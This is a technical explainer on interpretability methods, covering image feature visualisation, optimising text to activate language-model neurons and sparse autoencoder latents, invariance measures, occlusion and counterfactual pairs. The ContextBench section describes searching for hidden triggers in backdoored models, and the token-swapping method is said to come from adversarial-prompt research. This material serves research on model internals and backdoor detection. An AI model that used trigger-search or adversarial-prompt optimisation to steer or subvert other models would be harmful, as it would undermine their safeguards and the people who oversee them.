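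Nobody rated the top real images for these latents, so the test does not show whether EnergyDPS improves on dataset search. The raters also had no independent record of what each latent responds to, so a clear common theme could still be wrong.

EnergyDPS is also slow, taking 96 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. At that rate, its 400 images in the test would take almost 11 hours. Searching ImageNet for one latent took 71 minutes, but the same pass could cover every latent.

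### Is a realistic image a faithful one?

Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network, and that revealing a misleading feature may require an unnatural image. Under the soft constraint, q(x) is zero whenever p(x) is zero, whatever the value of β, so no sample from q will show the pixel pattern that excites the fur unit most. A researcher who wants to know whether an attacker could fool the network with such a pattern needs a weaker prior.

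A prior can also add things that the unit ignores. Görgün and colleagues made two images for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. One showed a whole mushroom. The other, made with activations weighted by their estimated contribution to the class, showed mainly the cap. The whole mushroom is easier to recognise, but the cap is probably closer to what the network uses.

Image-quality scores do not detect this problem, because a prior that is badly wrong for the unit can still produce pictures that score well. A repeat of the EnergyDPS test used a diffusion model trained only on faces, which is a poor prior for latents that respond to other things. An automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42.

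Even a high activation does not show which parts of a realistic image matter. In another experiment, the same researchers steered images towards activating a latent and matching a written description of a shark. As they strengthened the match with the description, the images' content changed markedly, but the latent's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Many natural-looking images can activate a unit equally strongly, and something other than the unit may determine which of them the researcher sees.

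The objection is weaker when the question is what activates a unit in normal use, because staying close to p is part of answering that question. A strong prior can also leave a network's oddities visible, as Nguyen and colleagues' cut-up objects and DiffExplainer's missing padlock show. However, realism alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the prior while keeping the unit fixed. If a second diffusion model, trained on different pictures, also draws wood for "padlock", the wood is more likely to come from the classifier. They can also check, layer by layer, whether the network processes the optimised image as it does real ones. A more direct test for the padlock is to add wood to real photographs and see whether the class score rises.

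## How is text optimised to activate part of a language model?

Image optimisation works because a program can make any pixel slightly brighter or darker. Text cannot be changed in such small steps because a language model's input consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

### Why the pixel method fails

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A program could adjust these numbers as it would an image's pixels, following the gradient to increase a neuron's activation. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried this on 924 neurons, letting the input be any mixture of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared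 with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron.

But the optimised inputs were not close to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Replacing each optimised input with its nearest word gave the neuron's most activating word in only 0.3% of cases.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. They acknowledge that the search may instead have found something like the fur unit's pixel pattern. The method worked better on groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers picked 250 neurons that responded strongly to it and optimised one input for all of them. The word nearest to the optimised input was the original word 67% of the time, perhaps because having 250 targets keeps the search closer to real words.

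Most later methods keep every token real and search for better combinations of tokens.

### Swapping tokens with the help of the gradient

A program can still get a gradient from real tokens by writing the text as a *one-hot encoding*, a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its current token and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying the table by the model's list of embeddings gives the same result as looking the tokens up, but the program can compute a gradient through the multiplication. One backward pass therefore gives a slope for every possible token at every position. For ten tokens and BERT's vocabulary, that is 305,220 slopes.

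The slopes rank the possible replacements only roughly, because a slope is reliable only for tiny changes and swapping a token is a large change. Suppose each token's embedding were a single number e, and a unit's activation were 4 + 2e − e². The current token has e = 0, so the activation is 4 and the slope is 2. For a token with e = 1, the slope predicts an activation of 6, but the true value is 5. For a token with e = 3, it predicts 10, but the true value is 1.

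The program therefore uses the slopes only to make a shortlist. It picks a position at random, draws some replacements from the tokens with the best slopes, runs the model on each altered text, keeps the one with the highest activation, and then repeats. This method, greedy coordinate gradient, came from research on adversarial prompts. We will call it "gradient swapping" here.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the shortlist on 50 sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B. The swaps that raised the activation used tokens near the top of the shortlist only slightly more often than tokens near the bottom, but the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When the researchers instead drew replacements from the language model's own predictions, they found many helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, that the gradient had ranked very low.

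Gradients are a noisy guide to which tokens to swap, but they can still work much better than swapping at random. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, searched for eight-token texts that move a model's activations away from a direction linked to an unwanted behaviour. For example, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the user's stated opinion 72.5% of the time. Texts found with random swaps lowered this to 68.0%, and texts found with gradient-guided swaps lowered it to 49.9%, where 50% means no bias either way. Random swaps also did worse for the other models and behaviours in the study. These figures measure the model's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about activations.

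The result also depends on the starting text and on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran gradient swapping three times from each of two starting texts, one written by the language model and one made of random tokens. Final activations from runs with the same starting text typically differed by 20% of the latent's highest activation on real text. Starting from the model-written text led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A single optimised text is therefore weak evidence of what a unit responds to most.

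The search gets stuck partly because many words consist of two or more tokens. If part of the right word doesn't increase the activation on its own, no single-token swap leads towards the whole word.

### Building a text from the model's predictions

Beam search needs no gradient. The program keeps a set of promising texts, called the beam, and uses the language model to find likely next tokens for each. It appends some of these tokens, each to a separate copy of the text, then measures the activation of every extended text and keeps the best for the next round. In the version that Cardoso and colleagues tested, ten rounds produced a text of ten tokens. The beam held 128 texts with 32 continuations each, so every round compared 4,096 candidates.

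Each round takes little compute because one run of the model gives both the activation and the predictions for the next token. But the program can only add to the end of the text. In this test, it also read the activation at the last token, so the token it measured changed every round. Cardoso and colleagues imagine a latent that fires only on the word "foo". The program would keep appending "foo", although changing the words before the first "foo" might raise the activation more.

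### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Gradient swapping alone usually produces gibberish, much as the plain search on images produces noise. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a regulariser to it and called the result evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO). It maximises

L(t) = s(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t≤i), tᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

Here t is a text of n tokens, s(t) is its activation, and m(t≤i) is a language model's predictions after the first i tokens. H is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that comes next. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. The average is low for fluent text. The formula has the same form as the one for images, s(x) − λR(x), with improbability as the penalty.

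Two texts from the paper show what λ does. Both activate a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example".

| Text | Activation | Average cross-entropy | L with λ = 0.1 | L with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |

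The garbled text has the higher score when λ is 0.1, and the readable text does when λ is 1. No single value suits every unit, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 and keeps one text for each. In every round, EPO makes 32 altered copies of each text by gradient swapping, then picks the best of all 256 copies for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one text, which helps it move on when the search gets stuck. After 300 rounds, the researcher has a range of texts, from fluent ones with lower activations to strange ones with higher activations.

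Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron responded to "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it even more. Almost every text with an activation above 5 contained such a phrase, but many unrelated texts reached activations of up to 5. The neuron is therefore polysemantic, which would not have been clear from its strongest texts alone.

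### How optimised text compares with real text

For the same neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's texts with the 64 top-activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. EPO reached much higher activations, mostly with less normal text. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for short pieces of the Pile, EPO's texts still activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than real text did.

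A broader test was less favourable to EPO. The researchers compared it with a scan of 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO's texts produced stronger activations when there was no limit on how strange they could be. When their cross-entropy had to be below 6, about the upper end of normal for text of that length, the scan did slightly better.

Sparse autoencoder latents may be easier targets, because they are supposed to correspond to recognisable patterns. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied EPO to latents in GPT-2 and the first version of Gemma. For a latent that seemed to respond to text about legalisation, the first run produced a mostly readable text that activated it more strongly than any example in a sample of 3 million tokens. Another latent seemed to respond to things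 being prohibited, but the texts optimised for it were mainly about meetings, so the researchers doubted their first interpretation.

Their work shows that a fluency penalty has its own biases. Gemma gave high probabilities to odd fragments such as "increa" at the start of a text, and the penalty therefore favoured texts that began with them, so the researchers had to put the standard opening of a chat message before each text. They also point out that text optimised for fluency is not a sample of normal text, for the same reason that the most probable image is not a typical one.

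### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 715 tasks for comparing methods that must produce text both fluent and effective. In 205 tasks, the text must activate a sparse autoencoder latent in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. In another 500, the method rewrites one sentence of a short story so that a different word becomes the likely continuation. The last ten use models trained to change their behaviour when a hidden trigger appears in the text, and the method must find the trigger.

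Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count. Texts with very low values often repeat the same word, and those with high values are gibberish. The upper limit is higher than Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6, although they used another model and shorter texts.

Graham and colleagues also tried to get past the limits of single swaps with two methods that can change several tokens at once. In *EPO-Assist*, GPT-4o reads the current texts every 50 rounds and writes new ones that follow the same pattern. In *EPO-Inpainting*, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, along with some others chosen at random, and a second language model rewrites the rest.

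On 102 Gemma latents, all three versions of EPO produced higher activations than the top dataset examples about 95% of the time or more. They beat GPT-4o at least 97% of the time, even though GPT-4o had seen those examples and a description of the latent. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and EPO-Assist did so on 57%, but with so few latents the second difference could be due to chance.

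Several differences probably explain why real text was competitive with optimised text in Thompson and colleagues' test but less so in ContextBench. ContextBench allows stranger text, targets latents instead of random directions, and uses the few real examples stored on Neuronpedia instead of the best from a new scan of 100 million tokens.

Some optimised texts also corrected wrong impressions of what activates a latent. The stored examples for one latent were mostly about recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. The Neuronpedia description of another latent did not mention that it fires mainly on the number "1". GPT-4o, which had read the description, wrote texts that activated the latent only weakly, while EPO found the number.

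GPT-4o did best in the story tasks, but it had the advantage of being told the target word. EPO often took shortcuts. In 8 of 20 sampled stories, it put the target word directly into the sentence. In a story about a healthcare plan, where the target was "rash" in the sense of "hasty", it wrote about shingles and fever, which made the skin condition a likely continuation. Such text shows what raises the probability of "rash", but it doesn't help someone studying how the model evaluates policies.

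EPO rarely found the hidden triggers. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one, as we would expect from a method that swaps single tokens. For one model with a broader trigger, the researchers then changed the target from the model's output to an internal direction they had trained to detect the trigger. With this target, the optimised texts produced the hidden behaviour nearly every time. This approach requires examples of the trigger in advance, but it shows how much the choice of target matters.

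### ADAPT

ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues published in February 2026, combines beam search with gradient swapping. It starts with three separate groups of texts and uses beam search to extend the texts in each group. It adds tokens in the middle of a text as well as at the end, so it can also improve the words before the one that activates the latent.

It then refines the texts for 25 rounds. In each round, it makes either gradient-guided swaps or swaps drawn from the model's own predictions, with equal probability. It always keeps the best texts in each group, because otherwise small variations on one successful text could soon fill all the places, and the program would stop trying different kinds of text.

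The researchers tested the method on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to include rare and common latents as well as narrow and broad ones. They compared each optimised text with real examples in two ways. The *activation ratio* is the text's activation divided by that of the top dataset example. The *activation rank* is the place the text would take among the top 15 distinct examples, from 1 if its activation is higher than all of theirs to 16 if it is lower. For example, if the top three examples have activations of 20, 18 and 15, a text with an activation of 16 has a ratio of 0.8 and a rank of 3.

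ADAPT produced a higher activation than gradient swapping on 70.4% of the latents, beam search on 84.0% and EPO on 78.6%. Gradient swapping did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them works.

The comparison disadvantages EPO. It scores only activation, whereas much of EPO's search goes into fluent variations of similar texts. It also counts only the best of six independent gradient-swapping attempts at each latent. EPO ran for 50 rounds, compared with 300 in Thompson and colleagues' experiments and 150 in ContextBench. All the results come from one model.

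Like image optimisation, ADAPT can target two units at once. Maximising the sum of their activations could raise only one of them, so ADAPT instead maximises (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10, where a and b are the two activations. With this formula, activations of 4 and 4 score 4,096, while 8 and 0 score 8. For one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT found a text containing "Stark magnet", which refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark. Some pairs don't work, because two latents that each need a different word cannot both activate strongly on the same token.

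### Does the text need to be fluent?

Thompson and colleagues want fluent text because people can read it and because it shows how a unit behaves on inputs only slightly outside the normal range. Graham and colleagues add that fluent text is more likely to occur when people use the model, and they expect it to reveal more about how the model works.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency penalty helps to reveal what activates a latent. They first tested whether it keeps the search from getting stuck, as a regulariser might. On 50 mostly difficult latents, they added the penalty to gradient swapping with four weights (λ), from 0.3 to 9. Larger penalties led to lower activations.

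They then tested whether it makes the pattern clearer. Three raters, one of them an author, judged texts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, the top dataset examples and three texts in random order: one from gradient swapping, one from gradient swapping with a penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT. They scored a text 1 if it had no visible pattern and 5 if its pattern was obvious and matched the examples. The penalty did not clearly raise scores, but ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than the others. For gradient swapping without a penalty, texts with higher activation ranks tended to have clearer patterns (r = 0.645).

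This is good evidence that garbled text can still show a pattern, but it isn't conclusive. The raters already knew what to look for, so the test did not measure whether they could discover the pattern from the text. The correlation compares different latents, and some may have patterns that are easy both to find and to recognise. The study tested only one penalty strength with raters. ADAPT itself uses a fluency penalty, which it increases late in the search, so its success doesn't justify dropping the penalty altogether.

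The two sides also partly measure different things. In ContextBench, five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences, and their ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94). But a text can read smoothly without making clear which word activates the latent. Saini and colleagues treat cross-entropy as a measure of closeness to the model's training text and do not equate it with readability. They got more readable results by starting from a sentence instead of random tokens. One search began with "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" and ended with "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which reduced the unwanted behaviour from 71% to 52%.

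Normal text is preferable both because it is clearer and because a model may process gibberish differently. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) optimised unreadable texts to have the same effect on a model's output as ordinary ones. The unreadable texts contained more tokens that are rare in the training data, and a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of text using a small number of the model's activations. *Intriguing properties of language models* reports that in chat models, the predictions for the two kinds are similar in the early layers, diverge in the middle layers and become similar again near the output.

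However, when Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, this usually harmed results on ordinary texts about as much as on optimised ones, so there is no sign of a separate mechanism for gibberish. They also optimised texts to match outputs, not to maximise one unit's activation. Still, the two kinds of text diverge in the middle layers. If a garbled text strongly activates a unit there, the researcher should check that ordinary text with the same pattern activates it too.

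## What do altered copies of real examples show?

Altering one thing in a real example can show what causes a unit's activation, as smoothing the dog's coat did for the fur unit. If the activation doesn't change, the unit is insensitive to that alteration, at least in that example. But it is hard to change one thing without changing others.

### Altering examples for training and for probing

Developers also alter examples to train a network, a practice called data augmentation. They rotate, crop or recolour a photograph, keep its label, and adjust the weights until the network gives the same answer for every copy. A researcher probing a network keeps the weights fixed and only measures whether the activation stays the same.

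The distinction matters when both use the same alterations. Suppose developers trained a network on rotated photographs, and one of its units has the same activation for an upright dog as for a tilted one. This suggests that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of what the unit detects, because a dog unit and a fur unit could both have learned to ignore rotation. The developers didn't train the network to ignore smoothing, so smoothing the dog's coat would distinguish the two.

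A unit that does not respond to an alteration may not respond to anything else either. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore requires an invariant feature to stay stable when a paraphrase preserves the meaning of a text and to respond when an edit changes the meaning.

### Measuring invariance

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, compare how much a unit varies between versions of one example with how much it varies between examples. They take n examples and m transformations, one of which leaves the example as it is, and record every activation in a table:

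A[i, j] = s(tⱼ(xᵢ))

Each row contains one example in all its versions, and each column contains all the examples in one version. The *normalised variance* is

NV = (average variance within a row) / (average variance within a column)

The ratio is 0 if the transformations have no effect on a unit's activation. If it is below 1, they affect the activation less than the choice of example does. Dividing by the variation between examples makes units comparable, because activations in some layers are much larger than in others.

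Here are some invented activations for the fur unit. The rotation blurs the fur slightly.

| Photo | Original | Rotated by 10 degrees | Fur smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Carpet | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Street | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test rotation, we use the first two columns of activations. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so the row variances are 0.02, 0.005 and 0, averaging 0.008. The column variances are 2.19 and 1.93, averaging 2.06. The normalised variance is 0.008 / 2.06, or about 0.004, so the unit is nearly invariant to this rotation. For smoothing, the same calculation gives 1.70 / 1.11 = 1.5, so the unit is not invariant to it.

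The result depends heavily on the examples. Leaving the street out of the examples raises the same unit's normalised variance for rotation from 0.004 to 0.38. A researcher who used only top-activating examples, which all have similar activations, could wrongly conclude that the unit was sensitive to rotation.

### What the invariance studies found

Quiroga and colleagues trained small image networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, using increasingly strong rotations, shifts or changes of size. They measured every network's invariance with the strongest set of transformations. Networks trained on stronger transformations were more invariant, mainly in their last layers.

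The researchers also trained 30 copies of a network from different random starting weights, and the average invariance of each layer was nearly the same in all of them. But the pattern changed with the dataset and the type of transformation, so a result for rotated digits may not hold for shifted photographs. Untrained networks had a consistent pattern of their own, so some invariance comes from a network's design, which makes an untrained copy a useful comparison.

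*Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) summarises two earlier studies that differ on where in a network invariance is greatest. Goodfellow and colleagues (2009) checked whether neurons that fired on an input kept firing on altered copies, and found that invariance increased with depth. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) found that it peaked in the middle layers. The studies used different networks and measures, which may explain the disagreement. Quiroga and colleagues tried the 2009 measure, expecting it to show more invariance in networks trained on transformed images, but it often showed less. However, they had replaced the measure's exact threshold with a faster approximation.

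Bunne and colleagues measured the class probabilities of two image classifiers as they increased the strength of each alteration. The predictions stayed stable up to a certain strength, which differed between classes. Rotation usually lowered the probability of the correct class sharply, but it had no effect for oranges, which look the same at every angle. For some other symmetrical objects, the probability recovered at 180 degrees. An average over all classes would have hidden these differences.

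In all these tests, researchers chose the transformations in advance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searches for changes that keep a unit active. It starts from a natural or optimised image that activates the unit, then moves the image's representation in a chosen layer away from its starting point while keeping the unit active. The changes it found differed greatly depending on the layer, so the results still depend on a choice by the researcher.

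For text, the usual transformation is a paraphrase. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. In one example, changing "favorite color" to "most cherished color" moved a latent from 128th place to 205th. With a limit of 128, that latent would be active for the original and zero for the paraphrase. A latent can therefore switch off because other latents now rank above it, even if its own response hardly changed.

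### Covering, removing and replacing parts

To find out which part of an input matters, a researcher can cover one part at a time and measure the activation again. For images this is called occlusion, and a program usually slides a small square across the picture. The importance of a part is the share of the activation that disappears:

importance = 1 − s(input with the part covered) / s(input)

If covering the dog's coat lowers the activation from 2.7 to 0.3, the coat has an importance of 0.89. If covering the head lowers it only to 2.4, the head has an importance of 0.11.

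The cover can affect the result too. A grey square over half the coat would lower the fur unit's activation from 2.7 to about 1.35. A picture of water over the same half would lower it to about 0.35, because water also inhibits the unit. A researcher who used the water would overestimate the effect of hiding the fur. Even a plain square adds sharp edges, which some other unit might respond to.

Covering one part at a time also misses causes that can replace each other. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two numbers, each measuring how clearly one eye shows in a portrait. If both eyes are equally clear, covering either one has no effect, so both seem unimportant, even though covering them together brings the activation to zero.

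In text, a program can delete a token, replace it with a padding token, or substitute another word. Deleting a token shifts the position of every later token, and a padding token in the middle of a sentence is unlike normal text. A substitute word can keep the sentence natural, but it adds its own meaning.

### Neuron to Graph

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) combined trimming, covering and substitution in a program that summarises what activates a neuron in a language model. In a made-up example, one of a neuron's top-activating texts is "The museum opens every day except Monday", and the neuron's activation peaks at 8 on "Monday".

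1. *Trimming.* The program starts with "Monday" alone and adds earlier words one at a time until the activation is at least half the original. "Monday" gives 1 and "except Monday" gives 5, so it stops there.
2. *Covering.* It replaces "except" with a padding token. The activation falls from 5 to 1, so "except" has an importance of 0.8.
3. *Substitution.* DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, suggests other words for important positions. The program keeps those that preserve more than half the activation. "But Monday" gives 4 and stays, while "on Monday" gives 1 and does not.
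4. *Building the graph.* The program joins the remaining phrases into a graph. Here it would show "Monday" preceded by either "except" or "but". Where some word is needed but its identity doesn't matter, the graph accepts any word.

The program can also use the graph to predict activations on new text. It looks for phrases that match a path through the graph and returns the activation stored with that path.

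Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in a small six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics chip. For each neuron, they built the graph from ten of the 20 top-activating texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

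| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Single-token list F1 | Phrase list F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 5 (last) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The single-token list predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that activated it before, whatever the context. The phrase list also requires the same five preceding tokens. The graphs did better than both in every layer, but in the last layer most of the firings they predicted did not occur. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to more abstract patterns, which many different words can express. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested a first version of the graphs on 50 neurons per layer and found a similar decline, from 0.74 to 0.42.

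Both tests used only each neuron's top texts, so they don't show how well the graphs predict weak activations or activations on ordinary text. The model's design also discourages polysemantic neurons, so results might be worse for other models.

The graphs are useful partly because a program can search them. The researchers searched for graphs in which the same token was both a context and a trigger, and found a neuron that appears to respond to repeated sequences, whatever the tokens are. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs.

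### Pairs that differ in one property

A researcher can write two texts that differ in one property and compare the unit's activations, instead of testing every word. The second text is a *counterfactual*. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides many such pairs for copying activations from one run of a language model into another to see how the answer changes. The choice of pair matters in the same way when a researcher only compares activations.

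In one of their tasks, the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. These are shortened versions:

| Text | Expected name | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nick and John met, and Nick gave a nail to | John | Nothing (the original) |
| Nick and John met, and Bob gave a nail to | None | No name is repeated |
| Nick and John met, and John gave a nail to | Nick | Which name is repeated |
| Max and Fred met, and Max gave a nail to | Fred | The names, but not their pattern |
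| John and Nick met, and Nick gave a nail to | John | The order of the first two names |

A unit that detects whether any name is repeated would respond differently only to the version with Bob. A unit that represents the answer "John" would change in the versions where the answer is Nick or Fred, but not when the first two names swap places. A researcher who used only the fourth version would miss the repetition unit, even though the task depends on repetition. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it can produce the right name.

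Edits that look minimal often change more than one property. The arithmetic pairs in *MIB* start from "The sum of 27 and 64", which is 91. One edit changes a single digit, turning 27 into 24, and the sum becomes 88. But 7 + 4 requires carrying a 1 and 4 + 4 does not, so the digit, the answer and the carrying all change. Separating these three properties requires a set of such pairs. For example, changing 27 to 26 instead would keep the carrying, since 6 + 4 = 10, while replacing the whole sum with 21 + 70 would remove the carrying but keep the answer at 91.

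Changing exactly one property can also produce a strange text. Another task in *MIB* states an object's colour and then asks for it, with four answers to choose from. On the original questions, such as one about pink salmon, Llama 3.1 8B was 92% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 70% when only the object changed, as in a pink banana, and to 72% when only the colour changed, as in yellow salmon. When both changed, as in a yellow banana, it was 96%. The model probably did worse on the single changes because they contradict what it learned in training. Two smaller models, one from Google and one from Alibaba's Qwen team, showed little or no drop.

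Even an edit to the format can disrupt a model. When Mueller and colleagues labelled the four answers with random letters instead of A to D, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. If a unit responds differently to the edited questions, it might be responding to the letters, or the change might just reflect the model's failure on about half the questions. Researchers should therefore check that the model can still do the task on the edited text before interpreting a unit's response.

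Automatic paraphrases need the same check. In one pair from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, the source gives Barack Obama credit for something, but the paraphrase contains only a disclaimer about columnists' views. A change in a latent's activation between the two would not show that the latent is sensitive to wording.

### Strengthening a pattern in a real image

Optimisation can also produce the edit if it starts from a photograph instead of noise. With no constraint, it makes unrelated objects appear all over the picture. If every pixel must stay close to the original, it tends to add patterns that raise the activation but are too faint for a person to see.

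*Feature Accentuation* (2024) avoids both problems by measuring closeness inside the network. It maximises

s(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph and g gives the activations of an early layer. The program can then change details that are already there, without adding new objects everywhere. Using a late layer for g produced distortions, because late layers ignore many visible differences. As in ordinary optimisation, random crops and Fourier coefficients help to suppress noise.

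The edited image can suggest why a classifier made a mistake. The network had classified an image of a barber's shop as a truck, and the program exaggerated the folds of a curtain until they looked like a truck's side. Top-activating photographs of trucks would not have drawn attention to the curtain.

But the program will try to add any requested pattern. When the researchers raised the "school bus" score of a photograph of an iguana, parts of the iguana began to look like a bus, although "school bus" was among the classes that the original photograph suppressed most. The edited picture showed what would raise the score, but a viewer could easily think it showed what the network had detected in the original. The researchers therefore show the changes only in areas that contribute to the original activation. They compare each area's contribution with those in many other photographs, because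 otherwise the most relevant area would stand out even in an irrelevant image.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) replaces the gradient with a smoother signal, which gives clear changes in ten steps without a regulariser. Ostrich necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. These images illustrate what the network associates with the class, but they don't explain its response to the original photographs.

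*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether its images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw a photograph that activated a unit for an unusual reason, and had to choose which of two similar photographs also activated it. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with top-activating examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant, but both were only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50%.

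### What nearby inputs cannot reach

Editing an example only tests inputs similar to it. Small changes won't turn a photograph of a dog into one of a carpet, so a researcher who edits only dog photographs may never learn that carpets also activate the fur unit. Foote and colleagues describe a neuron whose graph has three separate parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. Replacing one word at a time in the Dutch phrase was very unlikely to produce the Swedish one, so the program must have found both among the real examples.

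Large changes cover a wider range of inputs but are more likely to leave the natural distribution. Rotating or shrinking a photograph leaves empty areas at its edges, which the program has to fill. In a dataset of digits on black backgrounds, a unit that takes its input from the edge of the picture receives only black until a program shifts a digit there. The unit's variance across the original examples is then zero, so its normalised variance can be infinite. Quiroga and colleagues treat such values as anomalies and fill the edges of shrunken images with reflections to keep the pixels closer to normal.

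One way past these limits is to start from varied real examples and to make new inputs from scratch as well.

### The curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Detectors*, their study of curve neurons in InceptionV1. One layer contains ten of these neurons, each responding most strongly to curves at a particular angle. The researchers wanted to know whether the neurons detect curves or something that tends to occur with curves.

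They began with real images from the whole range of one neuron's activations, including the negative values that the network later replaces with zero. The highest activations came from clear curves, and lower ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images with no curve. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle, so those curves inhibit the neuron.

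Some images activated the neuron even though Cammarata, who had sorted them by hand, had seen no curve in them. The researchers traced which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the activation and found faint curves in many of these images. After sorting hundreds of pictures, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. Some of the mismatches between the neuron's activations and the labels were therefore probably human error.

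Optimised images always showed curves, even when the optimisation included a diversity term. This is good evidence that no second, unrelated pattern activates the neuron as strongly as curves do. The images also had short lines at right angles to the curve. Nobody knows why, though one suggestion is that real curves often have such lines, like the marks around a clock face.

Next, the researchers rotated real photographs and recorded all ten neurons. Each neuron's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred angle, and as one neuron's activation fell, another's rose. This supported the idea that the neurons detect the same shape at different angles. But a rotated photograph still contains everything else in the original, and researchers can't change the radius of a curve in a photograph without redrawing the curve.

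The drawn curves solved that problem. They ruled out clocks, and also showed that the neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and that colour and filling make little difference. As expected, tighter curves activated each neuron over a wider range of angles, because a tight curve contains more angles. Barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that photographs had not revealed.

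The remaining alternative was that the neurons detect any shape with an edge at the right angle, since they respond partly to straight edges. To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. A corner activated a neuron when either line matched part of the neuron's preferred curve, and did so most strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. The researchers then rounded the corners in stages, and the highest activation rose with each stage, which shows that the neurons prefer curves even though edges contribute to their response.

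Drawings alone could have misled the researchers about a neuron in the next layer. It looked like another curve detector, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Real examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the researchers concluded that the neuron detects tilted circles.

In a later study, *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers wrote the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand, based on their understanding of the real ones. The artificial and real neurons responded in approximately the same way to drawn curves across a range of angles and radii. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a good label, because weights based on a wrong account of how the neurons work would probably have produced different responses.

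Cammarata and colleagues expected the original study to take a week, but it took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance from optimised images and real examples. The extra work mainly ruled out other explanations. It was possible because a simple program can draw a curve at any angle and radius. Most patterns that units respond to are harder to generate.

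## Can a language model write the test inputs?

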